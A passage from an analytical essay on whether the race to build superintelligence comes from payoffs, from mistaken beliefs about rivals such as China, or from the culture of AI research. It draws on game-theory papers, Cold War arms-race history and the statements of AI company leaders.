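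In another of their examples, whether the United States builds superintelligence depends on how likely it thinks China is to build one. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and it considers Chinese supremacy as bad as human extinction. If it sees a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence while it holds back, it builds, because waiting carries the greater risk of the worst outcome. If it puts that chance at 5%, it waits.

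The ranking of outcomes also matters. Suppose the United States considered Chinese supremacy only a third as bad as extinction, and thought China's AI was as likely as its own to escape control. Waiting would then be as bad as an 8% chance of extinction, compared with 10% from building.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the danger must be before restraint is in a state's interest. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −C. If the winner takes everything, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth 0. A state that races gains speed, but its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys. A state that pauses takes every precaution and is slower.

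If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. With fairly predictable technology, a state that races alone raises its chance to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is less than 0.5 if C is above 1.6. If its rival is racing, a state pauses only if C is above 8.9, because pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%.

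The table gives the results of their formulas for two equal states under different assumptions.

| | Only racing is stable | Either is stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, predictable technology** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the prize** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| **Winner takes all, less predictable technology** | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

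Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Uncertainty about the technology also helps, because neither side can be sure that racing will win.

Their fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from a catastrophe. The trailing state races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. More trust wouldn't help, since the trailing state would race even if it were certain that the leader was pausing.

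In this model, states that pause still build superintelligence, only more slowly and safely, and one of them still wins. This explains an apparent conflict with Katzke and Futerman, who find a trust dilemma even though they rank foreign domination alongside extinction. Under that ranking, C is 0 and the equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model would race, because pausing leaves each with a 50% chance of being dominated. Katzke and Futerman's states instead agree that nobody will build superintelligence, so mutual restraint also protects them from domination.

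### Two companies and a moving safety limit

States in these models choose only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment. Pacing means advancing along the limit at speed g.

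A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing increases a company's rate of advance by 1 − g compared with pacing, so it adds (1 − g)α to the company's profit growth if its rival's path stays the same. If both race, each loses part of this gain to the other's progress and keeps (1 − g)(α − β). The outcome depends on how these two gains compare with the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster threatens companies that race. If the hazard changes over time, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.

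| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

At low hazard, both companies earn more if both race than if both pace. They would race even if they could sign a binding contract, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though their choice may harm the public. At intermediate hazard, both would rather pace, but a company that expects its rival to race forever does best by racing. At high hazard, a company with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if it is sure its rival never will.

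In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 lies between them. One company has a small lead. Racing throughout is worth 0.345 times the leader's current rate of profit. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 times that rate if the rival then paces, and 0.340 times if the rival keeps racing. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will pace is more than about one in six.

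Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces a racing company's speed advantage. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to make pacing the only equilibrium. Patience also helps, because much of the danger from racing comes later.

The starting point also matters. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety limit, the companies would give up too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up, and would be in danger while they waited, so they keep racing. Two companies that could have paced themselves from the start may be unable to do so a few years later, even with the same preferences and technology.

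In the middle region, the threat of a race can keep the companies from racing. Each company paces as long as both have always paced, but races forever once either has raced. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

But companies develop models internally before releasing them, and during that delay one could secretly race and build a lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is sustainable only if this delay is shorter than about 0.6 units of time, which is slightly longer than a racing company would need to triple its profit if its rival made no progress.

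Any delay also makes racing an equilibrium again at every level of hazard, though under a looser definition of equilibrium. If two companies are level and one races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on whoever is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators the same access as employees would do this.

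### Slow news and doubtful rivals

In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how slowly news must travel before two companies could race forever. Suppose the hazard λ is greater than α, so each company would stop if it knew that the other had. News of a stop arrives at rate ω, which means an average delay of 1/ω. With a discount rate of r, endless racing is an equilibrium if

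ω < rα/(λ − α + β).

In the example, r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1. If one unit of time is a year, continued development would bring disaster after a year on average. Endless racing would then require an average news delay of more than 15 years, or about 7 years with a hazard of 0.6. Slow news alone therefore seems a fairly small obstacle to restraint between companies that are sure of each other's good sense, at least when the danger is this great.

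Companies may not be sure that a rival would stop, and Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the rival is irrational and never will. A developer that dismissed the danger entirely would look the same from the outside. The table shows the value of each course of play, in years of current profit, when news takes two years on average to arrive.

| Course of play | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | T | 10 |
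| Race on beside a rival that has stopped, until the news arrives | W | 5.45 |
| Stop first, and the rival stops when the news arrives | F | 3.24 |
| Both race forever | E | 1.18 |
| Stop beside a rival that never stops | A | 0.74 |

Let p be the chance that the rival is rational. A company will stop on an agreed date if

p(T − W) ≥ (1 − p)(E − A).

The left side is what it would lose by racing on until it had proof that a rational rival had stopped. The right side is what it would lose by stopping beside a rival that never does. The condition holds if p is at least 9%. Stopping first, without an agreed date, requires

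p(F − E) ≥ (1 − p)(E − A),

which holds if p is at least 17%.

These conditions create three ranges of trust. If p is below 9%, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, they can still stop together, and endless racing between two rational companies becomes unlikely, with a probability of at most about 4% at p = 50%.

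Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also means that a company loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both companies wait for proof, neither stops. With p at about 8%, the companies can still stop together if news takes longer than about 2.3 years. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 years, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if news takes less than 0.6 years. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse between companies that barely trust each other.

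### How a few aggressors can start a full race

A race can also start when everyone is rational and almost everyone would prefer restraint. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's.

Suppose a government loses 10 if it is unarmed while the other arms. Arming costs between 0 and 8, with every cost equally likely, and a government that arms alone gains 0.08. A government whose cost is below 0.08 will arm whatever it expects the other to do, and there is a 1% chance of facing one. Every other government would prefer that neither side armed.

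A government facing a 1% chance of an armed rival will build if building costs it less than about 0.18, which is true of 2.2% of possible governments. That raises the chance of an armed rival to 2.2%, which leads 3.8% to build, and then 5.7%. After 15 steps of this reasoning, every government builds. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although each government is 99% sure that the other would prefer to avoid one.

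The fear spreads to everyone if

F(c)d ≥ c

for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with costs up to c, and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. In words, at every level of cost there must be enough governments with lower costs to frighten the next one into building. Suppose instead that low costs are rare, with F(c) = (c/8)², and that the gain from arming alone is 0.8, so that 1% are again aggressors. The spread can then stop with only 1.3% of governments building.

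Each government in this story estimates the odds correctly and responds sensibly to them. Yet the belief explanation fits the race better than the incentive explanation, because two ordinary governments that knew each other's preferences could both hold back. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the fear can't spread if even one side's preferences are common knowledge.

They also find that talk can prevent the race almost entirely when aggressors are rare enough, even though governments can lie and each has a reason to sound peaceful, since it wants its rival to disarm. In their equilibrium, ordinary governments and the most aggressive ones both send a peaceful message. Moderately aggressive governments, which care most about matching the other side, send a threatening one. Two peaceful messages reassure ordinary governments because they rule out the moderately aggressive ones, whose presence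 would have kept the fear spreading. Two threatening messages also lead to restraint, but if the messages differ, both governments arm.

The spread of fear depends on payoffs like those of a trust dilemma. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* contrasts them with the game of chicken, in which each side is more inclined to be hostile if it expects the other to be peaceful. AI development could have payoffs like those of chicken if a second reckless lab added a lot more danger.

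### Which region AI is in

If the material payoffs make racing the only stable outcome, the incentive explanation is right. If only restraint is stable, developers who race have misjudged their own interests. If both are stable, the payoffs allow a race, but whether it happens depends on what developers expect of each other.

At common estimates of the danger, racing is the only stable outcome for profit-seeking companies. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade implies a hazard of at least 1% a year. At 1%, the companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would race if racing together added more than one percentage point to their yearly profit growth. That is a small increase for an industry whose leaders went from almost no revenue to tens of billions of dollars in a few years. Tan's argument also implies racing, because a player has no reason to wait if the danger is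 equally bad whether or not it launches.

Other estimates of the danger lead to the opposite answer. The 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months that Gan used as a starting point implies a hazard of about 92% a year. If racing together adds 30 percentage points to yearly profit growth, and racing against a rival whose path is fixed adds 60, then only racing is stable at a hazard of 1% and only pacing is stable at 92%. Forecasts of the danger vary too much to determine which outcomes are stable.

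The companies in this model also lose only future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies counted harm to society too. An executive who expected to die in the disaster would have more to lose than the company's earnings. In a survey of more than 550 AI researchers that Grace describes in Time, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

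The best evidence for a trust dilemma is what the companies' leaders have said. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if the others paused, and would say so if honest. After Amodei called for pacing in September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also voiced support. But leaders can voice support whether or not they would pause, and in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium the most aggressive governments sound as peaceful as the ordinary ones.

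Grace's argument allows for payoffs that make caution the best choice even for a lab acting alone. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving towards restraint. They cite open letters from researchers, the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They accept that the room for a moratorium is still limited. Their evidence is mostly about people who don't decide how fast AI develops, and it doesn't show whether the people who decide have changed their minds. The companies are still moving fast, which is some evidence that their leaders don't believe restraint is best regardless of what rivals do, though those leaders could be wrong.

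For a company that cares only about profit and accepts a danger of around 1% a year, racing is probably the only stable outcome. Payoffs that allow both racing and restraint are more plausible for leaders who put enough weight on their own survival, or their country's, and what they expect rivals to do would then matter a great deal.

Companies might keep racing even as the danger grows. *Racing to Ruin* mostly assumes that the danger ends when development stops. But if existing AI stays dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh find that a company stops only when the proportional gain in profit from going further is below λ′/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate, λ is the current danger, and λ′ is how fast the danger grows with development. Suppose another year of development would raise profits by 8% and add two percentage points to the yearly danger, with a discount rate of 10%. If the danger is already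 10% a year, the threshold is 10% and the company stops. If it is already 30%, the threshold falls to 5% and the company continues, because it has less expected future profit to lose.

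## The argument that belief in a rival creates the race

When payoffs allow both racing and restraint, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and those expectations can be wrong. In a mistaken race, an actor races against a rival that isn't racing. In a self-fulfilling race, acting on that mistake causes the rival to start racing, which makes the belief true.

If a race rests only on one side's false belief that it has a rival, better information might end it. The belief becomes self-fulfilling if the supposed rival notices and responds by racing too. Both sides are then correct to believe they have a competitor.

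### How a false belief comes true

The sociologists William and Dorothy Thomas wrote in 1928 that situations people define as real "are real in their consequences". Robert Merton, who later named this the Thomas theorem, built on it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is a sound bank that, like any bank, has lent out most of its deposits. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. The rumour was false when it started, but whoever spread it can now point to the bank's failure as proof that it was true.

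For AI, the loop would start when American executives and officials said that China was racing to build superintelligence. The US government would then spend more on AI, drop safety rules and stop China from buying advanced chips. Chinese leaders would conclude that the United States wanted to dominate them, so they would spend more on their own programme and make it more secret. American analysts would report the Chinese build-up, and the original claim that China was racing would now be true. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, gave an early warning that the perception of a race would lead every country to rush unsafe AI into use.

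Whether such a loop keeps going depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose country A wrongly believes that country B has 400 missiles, and each country wants half as many as it thinks the other has. A builds an arsenal of 200 and B responds with 100. A then needs only 50, so the effect of the mistake shrinks with each round. If each country instead wants one and a half times the other's number, A aims for 600, B for 900 and A then for 1,350, and the race continues even after A discovers its original mistake.

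How strongly a country reacts depends partly on its payoffs, such as whether a larger force could win a war. A self-fulfilling race therefore requires certain incentives as well as a false belief. In a trust dilemma, for example, the false belief is enough to start a race if it lowers a country's confidence in its rival below the level at which restraint is the better choice.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

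The American atomic bomb project was a mistaken race for much of its course. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and annual funding for the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP.

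Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Americans didn't achieve their first chain reaction until that December, so their rival had dropped out before most of the work began. The original fear was reasonable, since Germany had not yet decided when Roosevelt gave his approval. But it took the Allies more than two years to find out that Germany had given up.

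Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND in the late 1950s, describes a second case in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the Sputnik satellite. The next year, the US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers in a surprise attack. Ellsberg recalls that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

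The table includes two similar cases.

| Case | What one side feared | What the other side had | What the fearful side built |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German bomb, 1939–45** | An atomic monopoly for Hitler | A research programme, with no full-scale effort | The first atomic bombs |
| **Bomber gap, 1954–57** | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | 30 of the new M-4 bombers in 1956, which couldn't reach the mainland US | More than 2,500 bombers |
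| **Missile gap, 1957–61** | Several hundred Soviet ICBMs | Four ICBMs in 1961 | About 40 ICBMs by 1961 |
| **Soviet biological weapons, 1970s** | A secret American programme | No programme after Nixon ended it | The largest biological weapons programme in history |

These cases show that mistaken races happen, but not how often, because all of them involve overestimating a rival. Governments also underestimate their rivals. One American estimate was that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

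### What happened once the error was known

Neither of the two American projects slowed when the belief in a rival went away, which suggests that this belief was not the whole cause of these races.

In late 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, learned that Germany had abandoned its effort to build a bomb. He left that December, and seems to have been the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than in the months after Germany surrendered. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that some colleagues had stayed to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Richard Feynman said in an interview that he hadn't thought to reconsider when the original reason for the work disappeared.

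This is evidence against a pure belief explanation, but only weak evidence for the incentive explanation. The war with Japan gave the US government a material reason to hurry, but hurrying to end a war isn't racing if nobody else is close to having the weapon. Some of the scientists kept working out of curiosity and habit, which come more from a field's culture than from its payoffs.

The American project also helped to create a rival, which it had lacked until then. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. The Soviet programme stayed small until the United States bombed Hiroshima, when Stalin gave it top priority. Fear of a German bomb led to an American bomb, which led to a Soviet one. But Stalin was reacting to a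 real weapon, and would probably have done the same whatever the Americans' reason for building it.

American missile building didn't slow either. The United States went from about forty ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1967. That year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in a speech that better information about Soviet plans would have made so large an arsenal unnecessary. The United States had learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviets had, but it didn't know how many they would build, so it prepared for a large number. Domestic politics also contributed. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara told President Kennedy that 950 missiles was the smallest number he could propose to Congress without getting "murdered".

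The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. McNamara described the arms race as a cycle of action and reaction, which fits the self-fulfilling account. It is hard to know how much of the Soviet build-up would have happened anyway.

In the biological weapons case, accurate information was available from the start. President Nixon publicly renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972. But Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat, and the treaty provided for no inspections that might have changed their minds.

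### Who says that China is racing

Warnings about the AI race story appeared soon after the story itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) discuss the risks of describing AI development as a race separately from the risks of an actual race. Those risks include neglected safety and a greater chance of conflict. They treat the rivalry as real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI.

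Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a US-China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasons that a race needs more than one participant, yet the stronger versions of the story come almost only from the West. Many of its promoters stand to gain investment, influence or lighter regulation.

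Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose author also co-wrote a study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of people citing competition with China. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead.

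These examples support the claim that the story leads to spending, though the Pentagon may have wanted more AI anyway. They don't show that the story is false, because people can profit from a true warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips and energy soon after writing that the free world had to beat China to superintelligence. Both a cynic and a sincere believer might do that.

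Companies use the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Transformer describes Anthropic's chief executive calling for tighter limits on chip sales to China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If belief in a race can support both policies, something else must determine which one a company prefers, and for Nvidia it is probably financial interest.

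### Whether the story is true

After the US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China didn't appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. Transformer adds that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across its industries, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would probably require.

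Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so the agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

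The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Amadori and colleagues also mention a Chinese government commitment of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its leading AI figures not to travel to the United States.

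Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest much less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, for example, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending doesn't necessarily mean low ambition, because a company may spend little when it can't buy the chips it wants. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

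Chinese officials reject the idea of a race. When a reporter asked about the global AI race in June 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and rivalry*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited the United States that September, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After the visit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (ChinaTechNews, *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without turning technological rivalry into permanent confrontation.

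One would expect statements like these from a government that isn't racing, but also from one that is behind and wants the leading country to relax. And China has shown little interest in slowing down. BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* reports that, days before Xi's visit, China's foreign ministry said American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt efforts at global governance. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

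The evidence that the Chinese state is not sprinting towards superintelligence is fairly good, though a secret project would be hard to rule out. The claim is much weaker for Chinese companies, several of which say they want AGI and release models not far behind the best American ones. Whether they are racing depends on how fast they would work without American rivals, which their plans don't show.

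### Where China's effort came from

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In this case a Chinese plan set off the American story of a race, which is evidence against the claim that the story caused China's AI programme.

The Chinese plan also had a foreign cause, but it was a technical achievement. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center calls this China's "Sputnik moment". Drawing on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, it describes how Xi responded by declaring that China had to lead in AI and setting targets up to 2030. Xi's reaction was competitive, so China's effort was never purely domestic. But he was responding mainly to what a foreign company could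 do, not to American talk of a race.

Later Chinese plans have domestic aims as well. According to Transformer, the most urgent priority of the AI+ Initiative is to strengthen the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems. China would still have these goals if Americans stopped talking about a race.

The best evidence for a self-fulfilling race concerns chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the restrictions are at least as likely to have stimulated innovation in China as to have held it back. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each provoke more of the other. But China already had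 its own reasons to develop chips, and in 2015 it had set targets for making more of them domestically. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger motive to buy Chinese chips.

The story may also have weakened people in China who favour caution. In July 2025, the American researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government released its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes the step that the self-fulfilling account depends on, in which an American announcement leads to less restraint in China.

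The next step would be for the Chinese state to make AGI a priority, and there is little sign of that. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This goes further than the AI+ Initiative, but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean AI with many uses. China's top leaders had already used the term in 2023.

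China's effort therefore seems to have had mostly its own causes. The American story has probably affected China's chip industry and its trust in American proposals, but so far it has not led China to race to superintelligence.

### What correcting the belief would change

Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could still provoke China into racing. They argue that the United States could then lose the race or start a war, or that both countries could lose control of the AI they built. War would be a risk partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength.

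One of their remedies is for countries to share safety research, even without an agreement. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would also signal that a country wasn't trying to win regardless of the risk.

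Some of the American government's behaviour doesn't fit the idea of a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would hardly sell its rival the means to get there. Transformer suggests this is because several officials in the Trump administration doubt that AGI is near and think of winning as getting the world to use American technology.

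In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition with China is real but questions whether reaching AGI first would bring a permanent advantage. This objection could matter more than the claim that China isn't racing, because if coming second is tolerable, a country could be wrong about its rival without serious harm.

Showing that China isn't racing would not settle how far the United States could safely slow down, because a competitor can overtake without hurrying. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, measured at its current speed, and China advances two thirds as fast. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in 18 months. If the United States slowed to half its current speed, China would need six years. If it slowed to China's speed, it would keep its lead. The belief that China isn't racing therefore supports slowing down much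 better than it supports a long pause by the United States alone.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. Proof that China was holding back would deprive those companies of an argument against regulation, but it would give OpenAI no reason to stop worrying about Anthropic or Google.

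## The argument that the culture of AI research creates the race

Two of the three leading AI companies, OpenAI (founded in December 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021), had founders who already thought AI could be extremely dangerous. Competition can explain why an existing company hurries, but these founders had no company to protect until they started one. Each new company also gave the older ones another rival.

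Some critics look for the reason in the culture of the field. They make four claims:

- People who build AI have come to treat extreme risk as normal.
- They believe that AI will arrive with or without them.
- They see superintelligence as the supreme prize.
- The people who founded the companies were those already disposed to go ahead.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable may still be horrified by the risk, and a founder who wants the prize might think nobody else would reach it for decades. The claim about founders doesn't require most people in the field to be wrong. Suppose 40 people could start an AI company, the real chance of disaster is 30%, and their estimates are spread evenly from 10% to 50%. If each would go ahead only with an estimate below 12%, about two of them would. The companies would then be run by the people who most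 underestimate the danger, even though the group's average estimate is correct.

### Why people build what they fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have warned about AI for many years, expect that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is their explanation of why people are trying to build it anyway.

They start with self-interest. An OpenAI researcher who fears the technology can reason that the company would build it without them, and that Google would if OpenAI closed. Meanwhile, the job pays a six- or seven-figure salary, with a chance of power and fame if all goes well. Suppose one person's work raises the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, and that this person values their own life at $100 million. The extra risk then costs them $1,000, which is far less than the salary.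 (The calculation ignores everyone else's life.)

Yudkowsky and Soares think this argument is partly true but overstated. They quote Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and later started an AI company. He said in June 2025 that he had held back for years until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Musk was already one of the richest people in the world, so curiosity and the belief that AI was inevitable seem to explain his choice better than money does.

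Yudkowsky and Soares think a larger cause is that people in the field have become used to the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Dario Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and the former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave a range of 10% to 90%. These figures measure different things, but all are far higher than the risks bridge engineers accept. Yudkowsky and Soares see a sign of this habituation in the way Amodei offered his estimate as reassurance, stressing the 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

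Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence that a profession can get used to an unnecessary risk comes from medicine. From the 1950s, anaesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades despite extensive study. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut deaths about a hundredfold. The researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote suspect that anaesthetists had accepted the old rate because it compared well with the rest of medicine. No race explains the delay, but anaesthetists had also faced expensive malpractice claims, so a financial incentive may have helped to end the habit.

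A more recent but weak sign of habituation appears in the document in which Anthropic offers its shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside the usual business risks. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show how calmly Anthropic's staff regard the risk of human extinction.

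Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism. They compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' warnings about the site and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at most. They suspect that people offer such figures, which aren't measurements, when they can't deny a risk but don't want to cause alarm. Overconfident inventors have died from their own work before, including the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded.

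Some people may not fully believe what they say about the danger. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman remarked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone really picturing the deaths of their friends would talk this way. They think such remarks let a speaker sound both visionary and unworried. They admit this is a guess about other people's minds. If they are right, models that predict a company's behavior from its leaders' stated risk estimates are less reliable, because a leader who says 20% may act as if the figure were close to zero.

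Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the people most worried about superintelligence never started AI companies. They suspect that in 2015 an executive could attract attention and a few tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. But anyone who seriously called that outcome unacceptable got puzzled looks. They talked to many future heads of AI companies, and say that nearly all had seen the arguments and convinced themselves that going ahead would be all right.

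Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not all of these causes are necessary, because people often do profitable and prestigious things whose harm is distant and easy to deny. This brings their account closer to the incentive explanation, since money and prestige are real gains. The main difference is that they think the builders are badly wrong about the danger. Someone who puts the danger at 1% has much less need for a special psychological explanation of why people build AI.

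### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

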